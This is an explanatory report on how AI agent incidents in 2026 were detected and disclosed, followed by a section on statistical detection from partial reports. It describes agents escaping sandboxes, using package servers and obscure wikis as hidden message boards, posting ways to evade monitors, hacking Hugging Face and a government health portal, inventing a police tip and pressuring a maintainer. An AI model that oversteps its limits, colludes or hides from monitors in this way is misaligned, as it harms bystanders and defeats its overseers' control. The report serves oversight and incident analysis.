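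Testers who work without a contract are freer to publish, but they have less protection. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which is what red-teamers do, and a company can close a tester's account. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Both laws predate modern chatbots, and it is unclear how far either applies to someone who uses prompts to get round a model's safeguards. A developer could remove most of the worry with a "safe harbour", a public promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith and report what they find.

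Testing AI agents also carries a newer risk of harming people who have nothing to do with the test. During the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. After a similar incident, a small research group might face a legal claim from the victim, with less legal support than a government institute has.

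### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made talking look riskier. In October 2026, the company dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The competing account is that they had been doing ordinary work with outside evaluators.

Both accounts could be true. Safety researchers have to share some unpublished details with the outsiders who test their company's models, and a strict reading of a confidentiality rule might forbid what colleagues had been doing for months. To decide who is right, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and with whom, what the rule said, and whether anyone had approved it. None of this is public. The dismissals are therefore equally weak evidence that OpenAI punishes cooperation with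 evaluators and that the three endangered its secrets.

They may still change how people behave. An engineer who doesn't know what was off limits will probably say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Documents can't fully make up for what staff leave out. METR relied on Anthropic's staff to explain what the internal figures meant, and at OpenAI the investigators needed a third visit to learn that PHASEONE was a name. Companies could reduce the damage by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator and naming someone who can approve anything else the same day.

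## What victims and bystanders saw in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Outside evaluators went into OpenAI after the company knew that its agents had done something wrong. Other people had already seen some of the agents' work without knowing whose it was. They included the security team at Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets, and the moderator of a German wiki for programmers.

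### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one meant only for internal use. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but they found a way to leave each other messages on the server that supplied their software packages, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. They then reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

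The table shows who knew what at each stage. It draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report about the incident and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using the message board, and some internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert about network scanning to a hacking test whose agents were using the package server as a message board. Advised that the test could continue |
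| 4–5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Late on 4 July the package server stopped working. The next day they found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover, and took the server offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's leaders for incident detection and response | Were not aware of the message board or of why the agents' communication mattered |
| 6 July | JFrog | Learned from OpenAI that its software had a flaw |
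| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Modal, a cloud company | Hosted a customer's application that an agent used as a base for the attack. Modal later confirmed that its own platform was intact |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that AI agents had broken into its systems and that it had told the police. Did not know which model the agents ran on |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
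| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Received an alert about odd activity around the package server and linked it to a hacking test. Saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | The public | Learned from OpenAI that its models were responsible |

### Missed signals inside OpenAI

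The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not. Ordinary division of labour is enough to explain this, so secrecy rules may have played no part. Three groups each came across part of the problem while doing different jobs, and each could deal with its part without asking what the others had seen.

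The decision of 27 June probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what the test requires, and an engineer who stopped every such run would stop many harmless ones. The staff were responding to a network alert, which had little to do with the more important problem that agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages.

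The crash of 4 July was harder to ignore, but OpenAI handled it as a software problem. Responders removed a password the agents shared, blocked the weak points on the server and reported the flaw to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board in a different way, because the repairs had blocked one method without changing what the agents were inclined to do.

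The sighting in late May may have been the most valuable of the missed signals. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) worked through a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to this timeline, OpenAI began training a new and "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting, and the model could read the messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI's report confirms that the agents that built the second message board had trained while the first was available. If someone had closed the board in May and asked why it existed, the later model would have had less chance to learn from it, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack.

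These tests ran without the automatic review system that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later ran records of the agents' behaviour through that system and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Checking a monitor afterwards, on behaviour already known to be bad, overstates how well it works, but even a few of those flags in June would have given the on-call staff a better reason to stop.

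The alert that started the investigation on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research servers, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face or the police. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

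### What the victim could work out alone

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, although it knew nothing about the agents' training or their task. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the alarm came from several related alerts. The company then used its own AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which took hours instead of the usual days.

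Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. A smaller victim without the staff or hardware to do this would have understood much less about the attack.

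By 16 July Hugging Face could describe the intruder's behaviour in some detail and had correctly concluded that AI agents were carrying out the intrusion, but it did not know which model they used. It considered two explanations, that an attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or that the attacker was running a downloadable model that had none. In fact, a developer was testing an unreleased model with some of its safeguards off, and no human had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from the intruder's methods alone, because a criminal's agents might have behaved the same way.

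JFrog and Modal were in an even worse position, because either company could have kept perfect records and still had nothing alarming to report about OpenAI. JFrog needed to know what the flaw in its product was in order to fix it, but had no particular reason to ask whether AI agents had found it. Modal runs programs for its customers, and an agent had taken over one customer's program. To Modal, this probably looked like a customer making a lot of web requests.

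### The match on 20 July

On 17 July, OpenAI asked whether its data was safe, a question thousands of companies might have asked after reading about a breach.

Three days later, OpenAI had a different reason to contact Hugging Face. Responders clearing up after the alert of 19 July had preserved files from an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing material. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. In the first hours of 20 July, the responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

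OpenAI's report says only that the overlap made it "possible" that the companies were looking at one incident. This caution was reasonable, because some of the credentials the agents used were exposed on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1. Together with the initial overlap, these two matches made coincidence unlikely.

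Neither company had planned this comparison. OpenAI asked for a routine precaution and found out that it was the intruder, which Willison calls the best detail in the story. Hugging Face may already have had the address of OpenAI's server in its files when OpenAI first wrote on 17 July. If so, the two companies together held most of the evidence that day, but neither had a reason to mention its part. OpenAI, as a customer asking about its own data, would not normally list its internal servers, nor would Hugging Face normally share evidence of a break-in with a customer.

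OpenAI blocked the hacking test the same day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything involving that family of models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

### A message board on a German wiki

In the weeks after the attack, four researchers searched the open internet for other AI agents, with no tip-off and no access to OpenAI. They were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. According to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, they asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on when it was only supposed to read. The model's suggestions included early wikis, and in late August the researchers found DseWiki.

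This old site for German-speaking programmers had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers found that agents filled it with messages in May and June. Many of the messages shared answers to research questions, apparently because the agents were working against a time limit. Others passed on ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions or hide from human monitors.

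The published counts all come from this group, but they vary by outlet. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news on 4 September, reports more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, and ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports about 18,000. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents signed with 3,700 different names. This is probably not the number of agents, since one agent could use several names and two could choose the same one.

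The first person to notice was the wiki's moderator, who deleted what looked like spam on 2 June. The moderator correctly judged that it was unwanted and automated, but had no reason to suspect that an AI company was involved. On 16 June the agents' activity rose sharply, to about 13,000 edits in a week, or more than one a minute. Three days later, the agents worked out that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst at the start of July.

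The researchers needed several kinds of evidence to attribute the posts to OpenAI. About half of the names suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen them. According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. The strongest evidence was that people connected with OpenAI had visited the wiki, a nearly dead German site that few people had any reason to visit. OpenAI confirmed the link the day after the story appeared.

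### What OpenAI already knew, and what it said

Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people also said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that denial does not address whether anyone else did.

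Someone at the company may have known much earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the posts stopped abruptly after the OpenAI-linked visits, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, some employees knew in June that OpenAI's agents were using a forbidden message board, days before the on-call staff let another group of agents keep using one. But Seetharaman and Satter describe the visits as coming after the episode, which would fit the later date. OpenAI did not say when it found out.

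OpenAI defended its silence by saying that it regarded the "wiki incident" as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such things. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes the company as saying that it was "past time" to define one. Before the story ran, a spokesperson had also said that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack.

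Both arguments have some merit. The agents mostly posted text on pages that anyone could edit, and even the Reuters reporters thought this was in some ways closer to spam than to hacking. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' notes is not clearly a case of either one. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so a regulator may have known before the public did.

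The missing standard does not explain why OpenAI failed to answer people who asked. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to the company after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. OpenAI also did not need a standard to apologise to the people whose site its agents had filled. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that the company had not been in touch, although the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "with serious alarm" about the new evidence. He also complained of restrictions on outside auditing (Blumenthal, 2026).

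The messages had been public for three months, but apart from the people running the wiki, nobody outside OpenAI is known to have noticed them. Willison thought a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on public websites, which is a fair reason to doubt that anyone carefully planned to hide it. Still, information on an obscure page can stay effectively secret until someone has a reason to look there.

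### The search for more sites

Publishing the wiki data let strangers search for similar activity elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to an AI agent and told it to look on other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

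Others also searched for sites the agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six individuals and groups in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten, and most had found the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. The link shorteners belonged to Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto, and one of the wikis was for a high school chemistry class in Massachusetts.

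Their agreement is good evidence that the activity went well beyond one wiki. It is weaker evidence of how much activity there was in total, because most of the searchers looked for names, questions or strings of text from the first discovery. That method finds agents related to those on DseWiki, but would probably miss agents from another company, or agents that worked on a different task and signed themselves differently. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

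The volunteers could read the posts but mostly could not tell who had been running the agents. Axios reports that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company, many held only a handful of posts, and much of the material had not been independently confirmed. The researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) thought these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, partly because they had permission to use the web. Confirming this would require comparing the posts with a developer's own logs. OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. It did not say how many sites its agents had used.

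The site owners provided little information. Reuters contacted owners of the more obscure sites, but none replied. Vanderbilt did not respond either, and Toronto said it was looking into the matter. Some owners may not have looked at their sites for years, such as a teacher who set up a class wiki in 2008.

### A false tip and a government portal

Two other cases involved organisations that had staff to read what came in, and the developer still had to tell them what had happened.

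On 18 July an instance of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was doing an exercise in which it invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

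The tip went into the site's records marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anonymous, vague messages are presumably common on such a site. The department learned of the tip when Anthropic got in touch on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. The screening protected investigators from a false lead, but it also hid the only sign that an AI company's model was inventing witnesses.

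Anthropic included the case in a report on 9 October about its models' unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. In most of the incidents, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked round a restriction instead of stopping, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and said that it was changing its training. It left some organisations unnamed at their request, so outsiders cannot ask them what they noticed.

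In a more serious case in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

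Emails and text messages released by the Australian government in November show how slowly news of the breach reached officials. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

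OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but both sides could have avoided the last part. To report that its agent had entered a government system, OpenAI used the same address that a hobbyist would use to report a bug. A phone call would have been quicker if the two sides had agreed beforehand which official to call.

### What outsiders noticed, and what they could not have

Of these four targets, only Hugging Face recognised what was happening. It had good monitoring, and the agents had gone deep into closely watched systems. DseWiki's moderator took the messages for spam, the Philadelphia site treated its message the same way, and Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. Better security would have helped Services Australia, but it would have done little for the other two, where a model had only typed text into a box meant for the public.

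Hugging Face's decision to publish may have mattered as much as its detection. OpenAI identified its own part within four days of the announcement, though it would probably have done so eventually because of the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review old test runs, where it found Claude's break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one of these cases Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four runs after being told that it was in a simulation. The search that uncovered DseWiki also began in response to the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had quietly repaired its servers, as many companies do after a breach, some of these discoveries would have come later or not at all.

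In every incident, agents interacted with a computer that belonged to someone else, and most did so clumsily. Some put "OpenAI" in their names on a public page, which made them unusually easy to trace. These cases don't show how often agents misbehave in less visible ways, because they were discovered only through public traces or searches that a developer chose to make.

OpenAI's own account describes activity that no victim or volunteer could have observed, however good their monitoring. For weeks before they reached Hugging Face, agents exchanged messages, gained administrator rights and ran commands on a server inside the company. Later, some of them replaced a trusted file on that server with a tampered version, which another test could have loaded and run. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. All of this happened within a research project that OpenAI regarded as routine. Outsiders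 would also be unable to see a model altering its successor's training data, or a team secretly training a model in a weapons skill.

Outsiders may also see less in future, even if agents behave no better. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cut back its research agents' connections to the internet and that Anthropic has ended live web access for its internal evaluations. Both measures are sensible, since police forces and wiki moderators should not have to deal with a company's experiments. But an agent that stays inside the developer's network leaves no evidence where outsiders could find it, such as messages on a German wiki, so only the developer's staff and anyone they let in can catch it.

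## When partial observations add up and when they do not

A developer's staff and the outsiders given access each see only part of a project. What any one of them sees is seldom alarming enough to act on, but several weak observations together can be. Engineers have studied how to combine such observations since the early 1980s, originally for networks of radar stations. Their results help explain when counting people's warnings is enough and when someone has to compare the facts behind them.

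### What one observation is worth

A worrying sign is evidence of danger only if it appears more often in dangerous projects than in harmless ones. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of seeing the sign if the project is dangerous divided by the probability of seeing it if the project is harmless. If an observer would see a sign in 60% of dangerous projects and 15% of harmless ones, the ratio is 4. A sign that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Project code names probably have a ratio close to 1, since developers use them for all kinds of work.

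The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the observations = odds before × ratio of the first × ratio of the second × …

In the Juniper example, the chemist's instruction to mark refusals down had a ratio of 18.

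With several observations, the multiplication works only if they are conditionally independent. This means that among projects that are all dangerous, or all harmless, one person seeing a sign doesn't make another person more likely to see one. Two people can still both see signs because the project is dangerous.

Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, began the study of this problem for several sensors. In the standard version, each sensor sends a short message based on what it observes to a "fusion center", which decides whether the signal is real. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, explain that designers could not collect all the data in one place because sending it between radar stations was expensive at the time. The same mathematics applies to an AI project, where the obstacle is secrecy.

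If the observations are independent, each sensor should raise an alarm when its likelihood ratio passes some threshold. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, credits Tenney and Sandell with the first proof and warns that the best messages for the center may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". A sensor may need to raise an alarm even when there is probably nothing to detect, because the center can weigh that alarm against the others. By the same reasoning, a data worker or cloud engineer who waits to be convinced before reporting will withhold evidence that someone else could have used.

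### Five observers and one project

In this example with invented numbers, one project in 100 is dangerous, and five people each see a different part of each project. Each has a 60% chance of seeing a worrying sign if the project is dangerous and a 15% chance if it is harmless, and their observations are independent.

An official who hears from one observer and knows nothing about the other four should raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 4%. If all five have seen a sign, the odds rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, and the probability is about 91%, even though none of the five alone had good reason to think the project was dangerous.

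Observers who look and see nothing also provide evidence. An observer sees no sign in 40% of dangerous projects and 85% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.47, so each observer who sees nothing roughly halves the odds that the project is dangerous. If one observer sees a sign and the official knows that the other four saw none, the probability of danger falls to 0.2%, lower than before anyone looked. If three of the five see a sign, it is 13%, and if four do, it is 55%. An official therefore needs to know how many people could have seen a sign, as well as how many reported one.

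### Choosing an alarm rule

In practice an official is likely to follow a simple rule, such as opening an inquiry after a certain number of reports. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists the usual choices: the center can act if any sensor raises an alarm, only if all of them do, or if at least k out of n do. Two figures describe how well a rule works: the share of real signals it detects and the share of false alarms it produces. These are the results for the five observers if everyone who sees a sign reports it.

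| Rule | Dangerous projects caught | Harmless projects flagged | Flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one report | 99% | 56% | 1.8% |
| At least two | 91% | 16% | 5.3% |
| At least three | 68% | 2.7% | 21% |
| At least four | 34% | 0.2% | 60% |
| All five | 8% | 0.008% | 91% |

In 10,000 projects, the one-report rule would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 5,500 harmless ones. The four-report rule would flag only 22 harmless projects but miss 66 dangerous ones. Which rule is better depends on what happens to flagged projects. If the official only telephones the developer with a question, 5,500 unnecessary calls may be acceptable. Halting 5,500 harmless training runs to stop 99 dangerous ones would require very good reason to fear those 99. It would make sense to ask questions after one report and reserve inspections for projects with three or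 four.

Counting reports is the best method only when all observers are equally reliable. Otherwise, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, the center should weight each alarm by how often that sensor raises false alarms and how often it misses real signals. Suppose an evaluator in the developer's office would see a warning sign in 80% of dangerous projects and 2% of harmless ones, while a data worker would see one in 30% and 20%. The evaluator's report is then 40 times as likely if the project is dangerous than if it is harmless, and the data worker's is 1.5 times as likely, so it would take reports from about nine independent data workers to match the evaluator's. If the center waited for four reports of any kind, it would ignore a lone report from the evaluator but act on reports from four data workers.

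Reports can also carry more detail than a yes or no. *A Game-Theoretic Approach* notes that a center does better when sensors send graded information. This takes more communication, but a few grades may be enough. Tsitsiklis cites work in which four or five possible messages did nearly as well, in some cases, as giving the center all the raw data. If this holds for people, a form with five levels of concern would preserve much of what an observer knows without asking for confidential details, which may appeal to anyone bound by a non-disclosure agreement. However, this applies only to independent observations.

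Whether people report directly or through each other also matters. Viswanathan and Varshney compare sensors that all report to a center with sensors arranged in a chain, where each one combines its own observation with the message it received and passes on the result. The chain is at least as good with two sensors but worse with many, because the risk of missing a real signal falls much more slowly as sensors are added. A broken link in the middle also does serious damage. A data worker's concern travels along such a chain when it has to pass through a team leader, a vendor and the developer's purchasing staff.

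### When most people keep quiet

Most people who see something worrying at work may say nothing. Suppose that only 30% of those who see a sign report it, whether the project is dangerous or harmless. The one-report rule then catches 63% of dangerous projects and flags 21% of harmless ones, which is worse than before but still useful. The four-report rule now catches only about 0.4% of dangerous projects, down from a third, because the chance that four particular people who have seen a sign all report it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%.

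A rule that requires corroboration therefore depends heavily on people's willingness to report. An official who knows that most people keep quiet should lower the threshold. Requiring two reports would catch 22% of dangerous projects and flag 1.8% of harmless ones. But this recovers only part of the loss. If everyone reported, the official could require three reports and catch about three times as many dangerous projects with only slightly more false alarms. Making it safer to report may improve detection more than any change to the rule.

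Silence should also reassure officials much less when people are afraid to report. One report and four silences leave a 0.2% chance of danger if everybody reports what they see, but about a 2% chance if only 30% do, because most of the silent observers would have said nothing whatever they saw.

The example assumes that people are equally willing to report dangerous and harmless projects, but they may be more or less willing to report dangerous ones. Someone who thinks lives are at risk might speak up despite the danger to their career, but a company with something to hide might frighten its staff more. If only 15% of those who saw a sign in a dangerous project reported it, compared with 30% in a harmless one, the ratio for each report would fall from 4 to 2.

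Requiring corroboration can also be unfair to someone who has no possible corroborator. Ferzan (2022) discusses this problem in sexual assault cases where several people accuse the same man. Several accusations may overcome a jury's tendency to disbelieve one victim, but Ferzan worries that juries and prosecutors will come to expect them, so that a victim gets no justice unless someone else was also harmed. Compartmentalization can put an engineer in a similar position. If only two people outside a project's management understand what it does, they can never satisfy a rule that requires four reports, however good their evidence.

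Acting on a single report can expose the person who made it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an employee who reports in confidence to an outside auditor. The employer never sees the report, but it sees the auditor arrive and can guess who spoke if only a few employees knew the facts. Richter and Kusner say this problem is particularly acute at AI developers.

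Their remedy is for the auditor to choose whom to inspect partly at random, so that an inspection does not necessarily mean that someone has reported. They measure the protection with a number, δ (delta), which is the most that adding or removing one report may change the probability of any pattern of inspections. If δ is 0.1, an employer that initially saw a 50% chance that a particular report had been made could raise its chance of guessing correctly to at most 55%, even if it knew about every other report.

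The same limit restricts what a report can achieve. With δ at 0.1, one report can raise the chance of an inspection by at most ten percentage points, and four reports by at most forty. An official who always inspects after one report, and never without one, gives the reporter no protection in this sense. Richter and Kusner also prove that the simplest form of randomness works badly. If the auditor sometimes picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports, it must pick at random nearly all the time to protect reporters. With five possible targets and δ at 0.1, it would miss the most-reported one at least 70% of the time, compared with 80% for pure chance. They propose adding random noise to a running count of reports instead, which did much better in their simulations. But this method becomes reliable only when one target has clearly more reports than the others,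 so it helps a lone witness least.

Whether such protection would help catch more dangerous projects depends on how many more people would report because of it. Richter and Kusner cite studies in which people who expected retaliation were less inclined to report, so the gain could be considerable. Their own analysis, however, takes the reports as given.

### Five people, one rumor

All of these calculations fail if the observers share a source. Suppose one engineer sees a sign and tells four colleagues, and all five report it. The official has five reports of a single observation, so the right figure is 4%, not 91%.

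Even a small suspicion that this has happened should change the official's mind. If there is a 10% chance that all five reports come from a single sign and a 90% chance that they are independent, the probability of danger is only about 8%. If the chance of a common source is 1%, the probability of danger is 35%. Five independent observers of a harmless project would all see worrying signs only about once in 13,000 times, while a single misleading sign is common. So when five people report worrying signs about a harmless project, they are far more likely to be repeating one rumor than to have each been misled separately.

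People can share a source without talking to each other. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) mentions two common reasons why sensors' observations depend on each other: they may be observing the same thing, or sending their messages through related channels. Both could happen in an AI project. A large safety test on chemical weapons might lead a vendor to hire chemists, a cloud customer to rent more machines and a developer to tighten access to the results. Three people might then each report something odd because of the same harmless test. And if every data worker reports through the same vendor and it discards one complaint, it will probably discard them all.

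Observers may also miss the same projects. Suppose a third of dangerous projects are so well hidden that none of the five observers can see anything, while in the rest each observer has a 90% chance of seeing a sign. Each observer still sees a sign in 60% of dangerous projects. But the one-report rule now catches 67% of them instead of 99%, and a sixth or seventh observer of the same kind would not help. Adding someone who can see different evidence, such as an auditor who can enter a tented project, would help much more.

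An official can often find out whether two people share a source by asking them. The LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 economics paper, illustrates this with a coin that may be biased towards heads or towards tails. Somebody tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss, chosen at random. Both see heads, and both put the chance that the coin favors heads at 90%. If they saw the same toss, the right estimate after they talk is still 90%. If they saw different tosses, it is 99%. If they tell each other only "90%", the best estimate they can make is about 94%. If they also say which toss they saw, they will know whether the right estimate is 90% or 99%.

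A reporting form could therefore ask whether the person saw the sign directly, when, and who, if anyone, told them about it. A date and a named source would expose many rumors, but they also make the reporter easier to identify, so the official has good reason to keep the answers from the developer. That risk probably doesn't justify leaving the questions out.

### When nobody has a reason to raise an alarm

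The evidence so far has been additive, meaning each observation is slightly worrying alone and several together are more worrying. Joint evidence consists of observations that mean little until someone compares them.

The same LessWrong review gives an example with two dice. Alice and Bob each roll one where the other can't see it. The chance that they rolled the same number is one in six, and it is still one in six for each of them after they see their own die. They therefore learn nothing by telling each other their probabilities. If Alice instead says that she rolled a six, Bob knows whether their numbers match.

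Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outside evaluator knows the serial number of the model snapshot it tested, while an engineer knows the serial number of the snapshot the company is using internally. Each number alone is equally likely in a harmless project and a dangerous one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. But the two numbers differ in 5% of harmless projects, perhaps because of a late repair, and in 80% of dangerous ones, because the developer gave the evaluator a weaker model. Finding a difference therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 16, raising the probability from 1% to 14%. Until someone compares the numbers, neither person has anything to report, so no rule based on counting alarms would help.

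Several gaps between partial observers are of this kind. For example, the three cloud providers each see only part of the same training run, and the biology firm never hears what the deception testers found.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) seems to offer a solution. In it, two people with the same initial beliefs take turns announcing their exact probabilities, each revising after hearing the other. They eventually agree, though not always on the answer they would have reached by sharing what they saw. The paper shows that such failures are rare. The review explains why by making the dice slightly unfair. Each number then produces a slightly different probability of a match, so someone who says "17.0%" has revealed a six.

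This result is little reassurance about AI risk reporting, because it depends on people stating very exact probabilities that others can decode. A cloud engineer can't say that a customer's behavior is 17.0% suspicious rather than 16.8%, and an official couldn't use such a figure to work out what the engineer had seen. Real reports are coarse, so they can easily lose evidence that appears only when observations are combined.

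Tsitsiklis gives an example in which a message is useful even though it isn't a warning. Two sensors see the same whole number from 1 to 4, where a higher number is stronger evidence of a signal, and each can send one of two messages to a center. If each sends "high" or "low", the center can't always tell what the number was, even if the sensors use different cut-offs. If one sensor reports whether the number is above 2 and the other reports whether it is odd or even, the center can always work it out. Because "odd" is no more alarming than "even", no observer would think to report it unless someone had planned the comparison in advance.

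Tsitsiklis proved that, when observations depend on each other, finding the best messages for such comparisons belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method, even with two sensors each choosing between two messages. This result concerns the worst case, and practical arrangements can be much simpler. They need either a common identifier that lets people match their records or someone entitled to see several parts of the project.

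A common identifier could be a customer's legal name, a chip's serial number or a digital fingerprint of a model's weights. On 20 July 2026, the common identifier was a set of stolen credentials that appeared in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. An identifier has to be distinctive because the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of reports. A thousand reports contain almost 500,000 pairs. If unrelated reports match by accident once in 10,000 comparisons, the official will find about 50 false matches. Matching on "a customer's load doubled in July" would produce many more, while matching on a long password would produce almost none. If each company invents its own code name for the same project, the code names will make related reports look unrelated.

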